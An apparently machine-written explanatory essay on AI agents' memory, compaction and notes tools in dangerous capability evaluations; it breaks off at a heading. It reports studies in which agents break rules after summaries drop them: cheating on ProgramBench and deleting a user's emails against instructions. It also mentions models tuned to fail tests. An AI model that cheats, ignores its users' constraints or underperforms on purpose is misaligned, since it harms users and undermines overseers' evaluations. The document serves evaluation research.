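# Should dangerous capability evaluations give agents external memory and note-taking tools?

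## What does it mean to give an agent memory in a capability test?

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could do serious harm or help somebody do it. The tester gives the model a task that stands in for part of the harm, such as breaking into a practice computer network, and scores how far it gets. AI companies run these evaluations on their most advanced models, and so do government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

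Developers use evaluation scores to decide how to release and protect models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body, describes the usual scheme. A developer names in advance the capabilities that would pose "intolerable levels of risk" without sufficient safeguards, such as the ability to help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The developer then tests whether the model has any of these capabilities and decides what to do next. Most of the company policies excerpted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, set thresholds of this sort. Anthropic's policy calls for stronger deployment and security measures when a model crosses one. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier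 AI Frameworks* (2026) applies the scheme to cyberattacks, where developers have to judge which safeguards are enough.

A developer can release a model with safeguards that are too weak if its score is too low, or delay or restrict a model that posed no such danger if its score is too high. Whether a score is too low depends on the threat model, a description of who might cause harm with the model, by what route and with what resources. For example, a state team with a stolen copy of the model can get different things out of it than a lone amateur with a chat subscription.

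So testers have to decide how hard to try to bring out what a model can do. Doing this after training, through prompts, tools, added software or fine-tuning, is called elicitation. Under-elicitation is testing a model so weakly that it scores below what relevant users could get from it. In guidelines from 2024, METR asked evaluators to aim for the capabilities that a plausible amount of elicitation would reach. METR reasoned that someone may modify a stolen or openly released model, that many people will try many approaches, and that a developer might have tuned a model to fail the specific tasks in the test. The minimum kit in those guidelines included a command line and "a way to manage long tasks given context-length limits", so it already covered memory in some form. METR described the recommendations as reasoned guesses and had not yet run a full evaluation by them.

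### From model to agent

A language model by itself can only read text and write a continuation. An agent can also open files and run programs, because software around the model, called the scaffold (often also called the "harness"), carries out the actions that the model specifies in its output. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". The scaffold runs this loop, gives the model tools and controls what text it receives at each step.

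In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) count memory as part of the scaffold, along with the control loop and the logic for retrying failed steps. A score on a long task therefore always reflects both a model and a scaffold, and someone has chosen how that scaffold handles old text. Separating the model's contribution to the resulting ability from the scaffold's is, according to Chen and colleagues, one of the field's most consequential open measurement problems.

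### The agent loop

A run is an agent's complete attempt at one task. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent works through a task, and agents in capability tests work in much the same way. Suppose the task is a capture-the-flag exercise, where the agent has to find a secret string hidden on a computer.

1. The scaffold assembles the opening text. It contains standing instructions, descriptions of the tools, a note on the environment (which folder the agent is in, for instance) and the task itself.
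2. The model reads this text and writes a reply. The reply is either a final answer or a request to use a tool, say a command that lists the files in the folder.
3. The scaffold runs the command and adds the request and its output to the end of the text.
4. The model reads the whole text again from the top, now with the file listing at the end, and writes its next request.

The cycle continues until the model stops calling tools. UK AISI's *ReAct Agent*, part of the documentation for its open-source testing software, Inspect, describes a standard test agent with one extra rule. The model must call a "submit" tool to give its answer, and if it stops without doing so, the scaffold prompts it to continue or submit.

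Memory is an issue because of this rereading. The model retains nothing from one turn (one reading and one reply) to the next. At turn 150 it has a record of turn 1 only because the scaffold sends the text of turn 1 again, along with 148 other requests and their outputs. The total text sent therefore grows with the square of the number of turns, as Bolin acknowledges, so a run twice as long involves about four times as much reading. Caching reduces the computation this takes, because the provider stores the results of its computation on the unchanged text and processes only the new text. But the text must match exactly from the first character on, so any edit to early text breaks the match.

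Models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words turned into numbers. Each model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can read at once, and the reply it is writing has to fit in that window too. An agent that makes hundreds of tool calls can fill the window well before it finishes its task.

### When the window fills

By default, the standard Inspect agent stops when its context window is full, and the software logs the reason. If the agent has not yet submitted a flag, it fails the task and gets the same score as an agent that never had an idea worth trying, so evaluators can tell the two apart only by reading the log.

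Testers have used this rule in practice. In the cyber test behind *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, the agent worked in a Linux machine with a Python tool, a command line, two tools for taking compiled programs apart and a tool for submitting the flag. An attempt ended when the agent submitted the right flag, exceeded its context window or used 2.5 million tokens. The last limit is a token budget, which caps the total number of tokens an agent may read and write during a run, unlike the context window, which caps how much the model can read at once.

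Testers who choose a ready-made agent also choose how the test handles memory, perhaps without noticing. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.agent*, the reference page for Inspect's ready-made agents, describes a plain agent that comes with no method for shortening its history. It also describes "deepagent", which is modelled on commercial coding products and has a memory tool and automatic shortening switched on by default.

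A tester would learn little about memory in particular by comparing these two agents' scores, because deepagent also has a planning tool and can hand parts of the job to helper agents. To measure what memory contributes, the tester needs an ablation, an experiment that removes one component and keeps the rest fixed. Inspect makes this fairly easy, because the memory tool and the shortening can be turned on or off separately.

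### Kinds of memory

Memory here means text stored outside the model. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this external memory, as distinct from internal memory, which sits in the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and in the temporary states of its computation. Chen and colleagues also distinguish memory from two ideas that people confuse with it, long context windows and long tasks. A long context window is a property of the model, and a long task is one that needs many steps, whoever attempts it. Memory is a property of the whole system and concerns whether information from an earlier step is still available at a later one. A system can have a huge window and no memory between sessions, or it can get through a very long task in a small window by summarising as it goes.

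Testers often report an agent's capability as a time horizon, which is the length of task the agent can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. An agent with a time horizon of eight hours at 50 percent succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. The time horizon does not show how many tokens the agent used or what its scaffold did with them.

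**Truncation** is the crudest way to continue after the context window fills. The scaffold drops the oldest messages and puts nothing in their place. The trimming option described in UK AISI's *Compaction*, another page of the Inspect documentation, keeps the standing instructions and the task, plus 80 percent of the conversation by default. The plain agent has an older setting that keeps about 70 percent. The model still reads everything that remains at every turn, and each message stays until a later cut removes it. The model can no longer access dropped messages, although the tester's log keeps the full history.

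**Clearing old tool outputs** is more selective. An agent's history tends to consist mostly of command outputs and file contents, much of which is useless once the model has acted on it. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a version for its Claude models that starts clearing when the text passes 100,000 tokens and keeps the three most recent tool uses whole. For older tool uses, the software replaces the output with a short placeholder but keeps the request that produced it, so the model can still see that it opened a certain file even though the contents are missing. Inspect's equivalent first removes the model's written-out reasoning from older turns and then does the same with tool outputs.

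Anthropic recommends clearing tool results that the agent can fetch again. In most programming work it can, because the file is still on the disk, but this is less reliable in a cyber test. A password that appeared once in a server's greeting, or the reply of a service that has since crashed, may not be recoverable. To keep such results, the tester can configure Inspect never to clear the output of particular tools.

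**Self-written summaries** are what most people mean by compaction, though Inspect also uses the word for truncation and clearing. Compaction shortens an agent's earlier history so that the agent can continue within its context window. When the history reaches a set size, by default 90 percent of the window in Inspect, the scaffold inserts a request for a summary. In its standard request, Anthropic asks for the task and its success criteria, the state of the work, discoveries including approaches that failed, the next steps, and anything else worth preserving. The scaffold then replaces the history with the summary. In Anthropic's worked example, close to 100,000 tokens of reading through files shrink to 2,000 or 3,000. The summary records that the agent has analysed 52 files and found three outdated dependencies, and it lists the remaining work. The model then reads the summary at every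 turn until the next compaction. Whether agents work as well after compaction is an empirical question with its own literature.

Inspect lets the tester choose a different model from the one under test to write the summary, and its documentation gives an example with a small, cheap one. The score then reflects both models. OpenAI's compaction service, which Bolin's agent now uses, replaces the history with a shorter list of items, including an encrypted block that people cannot read and that carries over the model's "latent understanding" of the conversation. Inspect's recommended setting tries the provider's own service first and falls back on a plain summary if there is none. The encryption seems a real drawback for a safety test, since a reviewer can follow what the agent did but cannot fully check what information it still had at the time.

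**A notes file** is a file or scratchpad that the agent writes during a task and can read later. The model chooses what to write and when, and it sees its notes again only if it chooses to open the file. Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes the version that Inspect copies, in which the model gets a folder and commands for viewing, creating, editing and deleting files in it. The scaffold carries out the commands. Anthropic's system also adds an instruction to the opening text to check the folder before doing anything else and to record progress along the way, because "your context window might be reset at any moment".

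As the conversation history nears its limit, Inspect warns the model to save key decisions, discoveries, file paths and next steps before compaction. Compaction then removes the saved text from the conversation and leaves only a record of what the model saved, so a note takes up room in the context window only when the model opens it. According to UK AISI's *Standard Tools*, the files are kept in a separate store for each sample (Inspect's term for one test item), so by default the notes last as long as the run does.

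An agent with a command line or a text editor can already keep notes in an ordinary file. The dedicated tool mostly adds the instruction and the warning. Notes alone do little for an agent whose run ends when its context window fills, because until then everything in the notes is also in the history. They start to matter once something else deletes text from that history.

**Retrieval** means searching a store of documents or past records and placing the matches in the context window. The contents can come from anyone, including the tester, the writer of a manual, or the agent itself on an earlier day. In the older design, the scaffold searches before it calls the model, usually by comparing embeddings (numerical representations of meaning), and pastes the best matches into the text. In the design that Anthropic calls "just in time", the model holds only pointers, such as file names and web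 links, and uses tools to load material as it needs it. Many products mix the two. For example, Anthropic's coding agent loads a file of project notes at the start and searches for everything else as it works. A retrieved passage stays in the window until truncation, clearing or a summary removes it, while the store lasts as long as its owner maintains it.

**Carried-over memory** is text stored during one attempt and available in the next, which otherwise starts with an empty context window. It is often just a notes file that nobody has deleted. With Anthropic's tool, a new conversation has access to the old notes if the application serves the same folder. For software projects that span many sessions, Anthropic suggests that the first session write a progress log and a checklist of features, and that each later session begin by reading them and end by updating the log.

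The tester can also supply the notes that an earlier run would have left. Inspect lets the tester put text in the notes folder in advance, prompts the model to read it before starting work, and can make the folder read-only. An agent that starts with such notes is not making a fresh attempt, which complicates scoring.

### An illustration in tokens

The following example uses invented numbers to show how window, budget and compaction interact. Suppose each turn adds 1,000 tokens to the history and the model rereads the whole history every turn. The model reads 1,000 tokens on turn 1, 2,000 on turn 2, and 1,000 × *n* on turn *n*. The total after *N* turns is 1,000 × *N*(*N* + 1)/2.

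With a window of 200,000 tokens and no compaction, the run stops at turn 200. By then the model has read about 20 million tokens. If the tester allowed 50 million, about 30 million go unused, and a larger budget would not give the agent more turns.

If the scaffold cuts the history to 10,000 tokens whenever it reaches 130,000, the first stretch lasts 130 turns, and each later one, starting from 10,000, lasts 120. Each stretch uses about 8.5 million tokens. With a budget of 50 million, the first stretch and four later ones bring the agent to turn 610 with about 7.6 million tokens left, enough for a little over 110 more turns. The total is about 720 turns, more than three and a half times as many as without compaction.

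Part of that gain comes from using fewer tokens per turn, not from avoiding the ceiling. With an unlimited window and no compaction, the same agent would use up 50 million tokens by about turn 315, because it has to read a very long history on each late turn. Compaction holds the average turn to roughly 70,000 tokens of reading, so the same budget covers more turns. It would therefore still be useful with larger windows.

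A small token budget can also end a run before the agent uses its memory. With a budget of 2.5 million tokens, counted the same way, the run would end at turn 70, when the history is only 70,000 tokens long. Compaction in this illustration never starts before turn 130. A tester who switched it on but kept the small budget could report that the agent had memory even though the agent never used it.

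These calculations leave out several things. They count no tokens for writing a summary, although the model has to reread the full history to write one. Five compactions at 130,000 tokens each would use about 650,000 tokens of the budget, or five or six turns near the end. The model's own output is counted only when it is reread, which makes a difference of less than 2 percent. Leaving out caching matters more. If the tester budgets money or computation instead of raw tokens, rereading an unchanged history uses little of the budget, but each compaction forces the provider to process the altered text afresh, so compaction has less of an advantage over an unlimited window. More turns also don't guarantee more progress, since an agent that has lost track of what it already tried could achieve less in 700 turns than one that hasn't could in 200.

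### The dispute

The mechanics of memory don't settle what a score with memory measures. METR's guidelines divide failures into "spurious" ones, which a modest fix removes and which reveal nothing about underlying ability, and "real" ones, which have no obvious fix. They list poor scaffolding as a cause of spurious failures, but they count difficulty compressing everything the agent needs on a long task into something that fits as a real failure. A run that fails because the context window is full could therefore be either kind, depending on whether a modest fix would have prevented the failure.

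Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, start instead from the cognitive scientist Donald Norman's work on everyday aids. A shopping list replaces the job of recalling what to buy with the easier job of recognising it on paper, without enlarging the shopper's memory. On their account, an agent's stored text works in the same way, changing the model's task without having to change the model.

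Some people see memory as one more way to elicit a model's capabilities. They argue that a test without it under-elicits the model and leads evaluators to mistake a limit of the scaffold for a limit of the model. Others argue that memory changes the task and that the score then measures the model and its memory tools together, a system that the people in the threat model may or may not have.

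## Can agents keep working after their context is summarised?

Compaction keeps a run going after the context window fills, but the agent then works from a summary of its history. If that makes it perform worse, turning compaction on only replaces one kind of under-elicitation with another. Two studies from late 2026 measured the effect with strong models, and their results look hard to reconcile. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, October 2026) reports no measurable drop in GPT-5.4's scores when it summarised its work about 15 times per run. *CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) tested an agent on tasks it had solved in three runs out of three. When part of its history was replaced with a summary, it finished only 56.7 percent of them on average.

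### Summarising earlier, later and differently

Salle and colleagues used one scaffold, the open-source coding agent OpenCode, and changed only its compaction. They tested four models. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview have context windows of about a million tokens, while GPT-5.3-Codex, the oldest of the four, has one of 400,000.

The tasks came from three benchmarks. In PaperBench, the agent writes code to reproduce a machine learning paper, and a language model grades the code against a rubric. In ProgramBench, the agent rebuilds a command-line program from its documentation and a copy that it can run but not read. In PostTrainBench, it has ten hours and one graphics processor to improve a small language model. Long runs are expensive, so the sample includes only three of PaperBench's 20 papers, two ProgramBench programs, and six PostTrainBench pairings of a small model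 with a target test. Each task was run twice per setting, so each PaperBench score is based on six runs. The error bars come from resampling those runs, so they don't show how much the results would change with three other papers.

The main experiment varied the history length at which the scaffold requests a summary (the threshold) from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. A lower threshold means more summaries and more chances to lose information. At 160,000 tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about 5 summaries per run, GPT-5.4 about 15 and GPT-5.3-Codex about 28. At 380,000, all three averaged 2 or fewer. Gemini rarely reached even the lowest threshold, so its results are weak evidence about the effects of summarisation.

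Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each scored about the same at every threshold. GPT-5.3-Codex scored about 0.60 on PaperBench with thresholds of 260,000 tokens and above, similar to the other models, but only 0.38 at 160,000. Its ProgramBench scores stayed roughly flat. PostTrainBench scores varied too much between runs to show whether the threshold affected any of the models.

It is unclear why the older model, GPT-5.3-Codex, did worse. Frequent compaction can't be the whole reason, because GPT-5.4's performance held up in runs with 16 or more compactions, whereas GPT-5.3-Codex's began to decline after about eight. Salle and colleagues suggest that newer models write better summaries, or that models with million-token windows were trained on more work resumed from summaries. A high compaction count may also partly be a symptom of an agent that was already stuck, because in the GPT-5.3-Codex runs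 with the most compactions, the agent kept rerunning the same tests and rereading the same files.

This experiment compares early summaries with late ones, not with an unsummarised history. For Claude Opus 4.6 this hardly matters, since it averaged only 0.7 compactions per run at the highest threshold, so some of its runs must have had none. The scores also leave out runs that ended without a valid submission, which a dangerous capability test would normally count as failures. Such runs were common on ProgramBench and PostTrainBench, though no compaction method was consistently worse in this respect.

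With the threshold at 160,000 tokens, Salle and colleagues then tested four alternatives to plain self-written summaries, and none did better. Clearing old tool outputs as well made little difference on PaperBench. Saving the full history to a file and telling the agent where to find it didn't help either. For GPT-5.3-Codex, it coincided with a fall from 0.38 to about 0.24, which is strange because the method loses no information, though six runs may not be enough to establish the result. Deleting the model's older written-out reasoning before the summary lowered GPT-5.4's score from 0.59 to 0.43 but didn't lower the other two models' scores.

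In the remaining alternative, a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote the summaries. Claude Opus 4.6 scored about as well with them as with its own, but GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.59 to 0.43, and GPT-5.3-Codex's fell by more than half, to 0.18. Inspect offers testers the same option. Based on these results, checking that setting on one model and reusing it on another could lower the second model's score by a quarter or more.

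### The rules that go missing

ProgramBench's opening message gives agents three rules against cheating. They must not copy the original program into their submission, must not use the internet, and must write an original implementation. In this experiment the summary replaced the whole context, including the opening message, so the agent kept a rule only if it had written it into the summary. The scaffold did prompt the agent to include "key user requests, constraints, or preferences that should persist".

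Agents often left the rules out anyway. Salle and colleagues found that the first summary in a run omitted an average of 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. The agent writes each summary from the one before, so later summaries can't restore a rule that has been omitted. Over all its summaries, Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules and never omitted all three. GPT-5.4 omitted an average of 1.76, and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73, including all three in 80 percent of its summaries. The pooled figures probably exaggerate the rise, because Claude Opus 4.6 summarises its context far less often, so the later summaries must come mostly from the two models that omit the most.

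Salle and colleagues' explanation is that most benchmarks limit the harm compaction can do. The goal never changes, no user interrupts, and the agent can recover most of what a summary omits by reopening the files that hold its progress. But a rule about how to work exists only in the context. To see what happens when a person is steering, they took 44 real coding sessions from the SWE-chat dataset and had a language model extract 269 instructions that users had given before a compaction. The next summary preserved 81 percent of them. It omitted 6 percent of the instructions about what to build, 36 percent of those about how to work, and 37 percent of those about what to leave alone. Using a second judge model from a different developer, they found an overall loss of 24.5 percent instead of 19, with a similar pattern across the types of instruction.

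Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, measured much heavier losses. They inserted instructions such as "do not delete any emails until I confirm" into long conversations and agent histories, mostly of about 100,000 tokens, and had several models summarise them. On average, 17 percent of the instructions survived. The best model they tried, GPT-5.4-mini, kept 98 percent of the instructions in one setting and 6.7 percent in another.

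The gap between 17 and 81 percent has several likely causes. Wang and colleagues used mostly small or open-weight models, and the instructions they inserted had little to do with the surrounding text. Many of the SWE-chat instructions, by contrast, described the product itself, which the summary needs to cover for the work to continue. Artificial insertion doesn't fully explain the gap, though. Wang and colleagues also tested 126 constraints that occurred naturally in software bug reports, and no summariser kept more than 28.6 percent of them. In both studies, summaries were especially poor at keeping instructions about how to work.

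Agents break a rule more often when the summary has left it out, though not every time. In one of Wang and colleagues' experiments, a user asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told. Before the context was summarised, the agent deleted nothing in 100 sessions. Afterwards, when the user said something like "continue", it deleted emails in 30. It did so in 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary had kept the instruction, and in 28 of the 75 where it had not. *Governance Decay* (2026) reports violations in 38 percent of cases where the summary had lost a constraint and in none where the constraint survived, although the pool of cases includes deliberately hostile conditions.

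On ProgramBench, the link between omitted rules and cheating is much weaker. Salle and colleagues write that cheating began before the first compaction, so missing rules cannot explain why agents started. The counts in their appendix support this only for Claude Opus 4.6. It broke a rule before any compaction in 10 of its 12 cheating runs, typically within the first 30 or so of about 1,400 steps. GPT-5.4 did so in 1 of 11 cheating runs, and GPT-5.3-Codex in none of 10. These two models mostly broke a rule after a summary had omitted it, but their summaries omitted most rules most of the time, so the timing is weak evidence that the omissions caused the cheating.

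A better comparison leaves out the runs in which agents cheated early and follows each rule from one compaction to the next. Agents broke a rule omitted from the summary in 23 of 3,940 cases (0.6 percent) and a preserved one in 3 of 1,040 (0.3 percent), a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.33). This result may differ from the email experiment's because the forbidden act there was the obvious next step and only the instruction ruled it out, whereas an agent rebuilding a program can carry on honestly without remembering that cheating was forbidden.

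These losses matter to testers because dangerous capability tests depend on the same sort of rule. Testers running a cyber exercise might tell the agent to attack only certain machines, not to search for a published solution and to leave the scoring software alone. If the agent forgets these rules and takes a shortcut, its score may include an attack that it never carried out. An agent that strays outside the permitted network is also a hazard.

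Headline scores may not reveal rule-breaking. When Salle and colleagues gave a score of zero to every run that broke a rule, scores fell from 0.03 below the task average in runs with no compaction to 0.28 below it in runs with 32 or more, while the ordinary scores stayed flat. Runs with more compactions are also longer, which gives agents more time to cheat, so this doesn't show that compaction caused the drop. Testers should still check for cheating separately, and most carefully in long runs.

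Most of the loss looks easy to prevent. OpenCode kept the standing instructions unchanged at each compaction and summarised only the rest, so a tester could put the rules in those instructions or set the scaffold to keep the opening message verbatim. For instructions that arrive partway through, Wang and colleagues had a small model copy each one into a separate list, which the scaffold attached to every summary. This preserved more than 90 percent of them. An agent can still break a rule that remains in its context. In the email experiment, the agent deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions even when the user restated the rule after compaction.

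### Solved three times, then summarised

Chen and colleagues (a different group from the one that wrote the survey of long tasks) built CompAct-Bench to test the effect of a single compaction. It has 79 web-search tasks, 96 coding tasks that involve fixing real software bugs, and 25 office tasks that involve files and tools. They ran an agent three times on each candidate task and kept only the tasks it solved every time. They then took one successful run per task and stopped it a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. One of 12 models then summarised the history so far in about a tenth of its length.

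The original agent resumed from that point with the task instructions, the summary and the files as they stood. This agent was always Claude Opus 4.8 for search and coding tasks and GPT-5.5 Codex for office work, whichever model had written the summary. It could take only as many further actions as the successful run had needed after that point. If that run took 30 actions and the summary came after the fifteenth, the agent had 15 left.

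The agent finished 68.5 percent of tasks when Claude Opus 5, the best of the 12 models, wrote the summaries, and 46.0 percent when the worst model did. Averaged over all 12 models, it finished 74 percent of the coding tasks, 43 percent of the search tasks and 32 percent of the office tasks. In 92 to 98 percent of failures, depending on the kind of task, the agent ran out of actions. Failing agents were more likely to repeat finished work when the summary had left out an important fact.

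A summary can also help. In one search task, the agent had spent 145 rounds looking for an academic article without settling on a candidate. The right article had appeared in the results of round 22, but the agent had never opened it. While writing its summary, GPT-5.6-Sol identified the unopened article as a likely answer. The agent then confirmed it in three actions, whereas the original run had needed another 49.

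### Why the two results differ

Some of the fall from 100 percent arises because Chen and colleagues chose tasks that the agent had solved three times in a row, which may have taken a little luck. If every success rate between 0 and 1 were equally likely beforehand, three successes out of three would imply an expected success rate of about 80 percent on a fresh run, even without compaction. The true figure is probably higher, because agents tend to succeed at a given task either almost always or almost never, and because the agent here resumes partway through a successful run. Still, a score that starts at 100 percent can only fall. In Salle and colleagues' experiments the scores started well below the maximum (about 0.60 on PaperBench, for example), so a fresh start after a summary could raise or lower them.

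The limit on actions probably matters more. Even if the agent resumed with its full history, its second ending would be about as likely to be longer than the original as shorter, and every longer one would count as a failure. Ties aside, a limit this tight could fail close to half of that agent's continuations. Chen and colleagues did not include a control in their main experiments that resumes with the full history under the same limit, so it is unclear how much of the loss the summaries caused. They point out that search tasks with more actions remaining were not clearly easier, but this doesn't answer the objection, because the limit is equally tight however many actions remain.

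The comparison between summarisers is still valid despite this problem. All 12 models had the same tasks and limits, so the 22-point gap between the best and worst must come from the summaries they wrote.

CompAct-Bench also summarises in conditions that few real scaffolds would create. The coding histories averaged only 2,300 to 5,500 tokens, depending on the stopping point, and a summary a tenth as long is just a paragraph or two. Anthropic's worked example in the previous section shrank a history even further, to 2 or 3 percent, but that still left 2,000 to 3,000 tokens for the summary, and the model could choose the length.

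*You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) compares agents' scores on ordinary benchmark tasks with frequent compaction and with the full history. This is close to the control that CompAct-Bench lacks. On four of the paper's six long-task benchmarks, the agent summarised whenever its history reached a threshold between 12,000 and 36,000 tokens. Compared with keeping the full history, this changed Claude Opus 4.5's scores by −3.7 to +5.6 points and GPT-5.6 Sol's by −3.3 to +4.4. One of the six benchmarks is SWE-bench Verified, the source of CompAct-Bench's coding tasks. It therefore seems likely that the action limit and the forced brevity account for much of the loss on coding.

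The search tasks differ, and here CompAct-Bench offers good evidence for Salle and colleagues' explanation about files. Chen and colleagues also resumed tasks without a summary, which shows how much the agent could work out from its surroundings. The table gives the percentage of tasks finished, grouped by how far the original run had got. The rows with a summary are averages over the 12 summarising models.

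| Condition | A quarter through | Halfway | Three quarters through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, with summary and edited files | 64.0 | 72.7 | 86.1 |
| Coding, edited files only | 66.7 | 58.1 | 71.9 |
| Coding, neither | 48.5 | 35.5 | 15.6 |
| Search, with summary | 52.9 | 42.6 | 34.6 |
| Search, no summary | 26.9 | 15.4 | 7.4 |

On coding tasks, an agent with no record of its earlier work still finished 72 percent at the latest stopping point, because most of the fix was already in the files. On web search tasks, the agent's progress is only in its history, so more of it depends on the summary as the run goes on, and the results get worse. At the late stopping point, the agent finished only about a third of the search tasks. The action limit alone would be expected to allow more than that, so some of the loss probably comes from relying on the summary.

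Summarising an agent's context can hurt its performance even when it can look information up again. Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, used AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps where an agent can repeat any earlier query. With summaries instead of the full history, the agent succeeded less often and was less consistent, solving more tasks in only one of two runs. Immediately after its context was summarised, it attempted more actions that the apps rejected, and it soon began repeating earlier actions.

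Min and colleagues think the agent loses track of where it is in the task. Under their tightest limit on history length, they sampled its next action when it should have declared the task finished. It did so 45 percent of the time with a summary and 67 percent of the time with the full history. They call the study preliminary. These measurements all come from one model, MiniMax-M3, with histories capped at 2,000 to 16,000 tokens, far less than a tester would normally allow.

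These studies suggest that a strong model with a large context window loses little from compaction when its progress is in files, but can lose a lot when its progress consists of things it has learned. A cyber test probably falls between these two cases, because the agent keeps the programs it has written but can lose track of which approaches have failed. None of the benchmarks in these studies tests a dangerous capability, but the UK AI Security Institute's large-budget studies, covered in a later section, do.

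### Models trained to summarise

The models in these experiments differ in how well they summarise, and developers can train the skill directly. Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *CompactionRL*, did so with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training makes the choices that led to success more likely. Standard training of this kind ends an attempt when the context window fills, so the model never practises working from a summary. Li and colleagues built compaction into the attempts:

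1. The agent works on a coding task until fewer than 10,240 tokens remain in its window of 64,000 or 80,000.
2. It writes a summary, then continues from the summary and its two most recent turns. This can happen up to three times per attempt.
3. At the end, the attempt earns a reward if the agent has solved the task. Training applies this one reward to everything the model wrote, summaries included.

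Nobody grades the summaries separately. A summary counts as good if the agent that relied on it went on to succeed.

When one reward is shared across a long attempt, counting every stretch equally would distort the training, because summaries are much shorter than stretches of work. Li and colleagues therefore count every token equally. They also multiply the credit for each stretch by (γλ)^*N*, where *N* is the number of tokens the model wrote after that stretch and γλ is a constant just below 1, so earlier stretches get less credit. Otherwise, training would treat an early summary as if success had followed immediately. One model scored 66.4 percent on SWE-bench Verified with both corrections, 60.0 percent without equal token weights and 63.0 percent without the reduction for distance. The signal is crude even with these corrections. *RECAP* (2026), a later training method, starts from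 the objection that the final reward is a noisy guide to the quality of any single summary, because so much happens afterwards.

Li and colleagues trained two open models and tested them on 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with and without compaction. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over repeated evaluations.

| Model and training | Compaction off | Compaction on |
|---|---|---|
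| GLM-4.7-Flash, no reinforcement learning | 47.3 | 50.5 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, standard reinforcement learning | 52.5 | 48.2 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, CompactionRL | not reported | 56.0 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, no reinforcement learning | 57.8 | 59.8 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, standard reinforcement learning | 58.3 | 62.5 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, CompactionRL | 59.1 | 66.4 |

Compaction can hurt performance, as the row for GLM-4.7-Flash with standard training shows. Turning it on lowered the model's score by about four points, even though it gave the agent up to four times as much room to work. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, the same model fell from 16.9 to 12.4 percent. It had learned to work with its full history available and did worse without it.

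GLM-4.5-Air shows the opposite risk, that testing without compaction can hide the effect of training. A tester who ran the CompactionRL version without compaction would measure 59.1 percent and conclude that the training had achieved almost nothing. With compaction on, the same model scored 66.4 percent. Lengthening the context window to 160,000 tokens without compaction raised the score to only 61.8 percent. Allowing just one summary gave 65.3 percent, so most of the gain came from the first summary.

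Summary quality accounts for part of these differences. When Li and colleagues kept GLM-4.7-Flash as the agent and changed only the model that wrote its summaries, the agent's score ranged from 49.0 to 55.5 percent. It scored highest with summaries from another developer's model rather than its own, so an outside summariser doesn't always hurt performance, despite Salle and colleagues' poor results with Claude Haiku 4.5.

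A tester therefore can't treat any one compaction setting as neutral for every model. It is safer to find out whether and how the developer trained the model with compaction, and to test it with and without compaction if the developer won't say. This kind of training is already used outside experiments. Li and colleagues report that GLM-5.2, a much larger open model, was trained with compaction, and Salle and colleagues note that the software company Cursor also trains its Composer coding model with self-written summaries. In such models, the habit of working from summaries is partly in the weights, which complicates the later question of where the model ends and its scaffold begins.

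## Do notes files and scratchpads improve results?

Studies disagree about whether giving agents notes improves their scores. Notes should help on long tasks, because an agent can write down a password or a dead end when it finds one and look it up later, whereas a compaction summary has to cover everything at once, at a moment the scaffold picks. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026), the largest direct comparison, tested ten models with a scratchpad and found that none scored higher on long tasks. Two other studies from the same year report that well-organised memory multiplied scores by two to four. All three studies call what they tested memory, but their baseline agents differed in how much they could already remember, which accounts for much of the disagreement.

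### A scratchpad for ten models

Khanal and colleagues built 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. The tasks are split equally into four groups by how long they take a person: up to five minutes, five to 30 minutes, 30 minutes to two hours, and more than two hours. Ten open-weight models, ranging in size from Llama 3.1 8B to the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5, attempted each task three times with each of two scaffolds, for a total of 23,392 completed runs.

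One scaffold was a plain agent loop. The other added a tool for saving notes and inserted all saved notes into the standing instructions at every turn. Scores run from 0 to 1 and include partial credit. In a task about a slow database query, for example, finding the cause earns 0.25 and a fix that cuts the number of queries adds 0.35.

On tasks that take a person more than half an hour, Kimi K2.5 dropped the most with the scratchpad, from 0.85 to 0.71. Mistral Small 3.2 dropped from 0.71 to 0.58. Qwen3 30B dropped by 0.08 and Mistral Nemo by 0.06. The other six models changed by 0.03 or less. Khanal and colleagues count six models as hurt by the scratchpad and four as unaffected.

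Most of these figures are weak evidence on their own. They have no error bars, and the labels are inconsistent, with a drop of 0.03 counted as neutral for DeepSeek V3 but as harm for GLM-4.5 Air and Llama 3.3 70B. Some models also had quite different results in a 19-task trial before the main study. Llama 3.3 70B lost 0.13 in the trial and 0.03 in the main study, while Mistral Nemo gained 0.05 and then lost 0.06. But all ten changes in the main study are at or below zero, with an average loss of about 0.05. If the scratchpad had no effect, all ten would fall at or below zero by chance only about once in a thousand times. The scratchpad therefore probably did some harm in this set-up, and the losses for Kimi K2.5 and Mistral Small 3.2 look too large to be noise.

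### Why the scratchpad may have hurt

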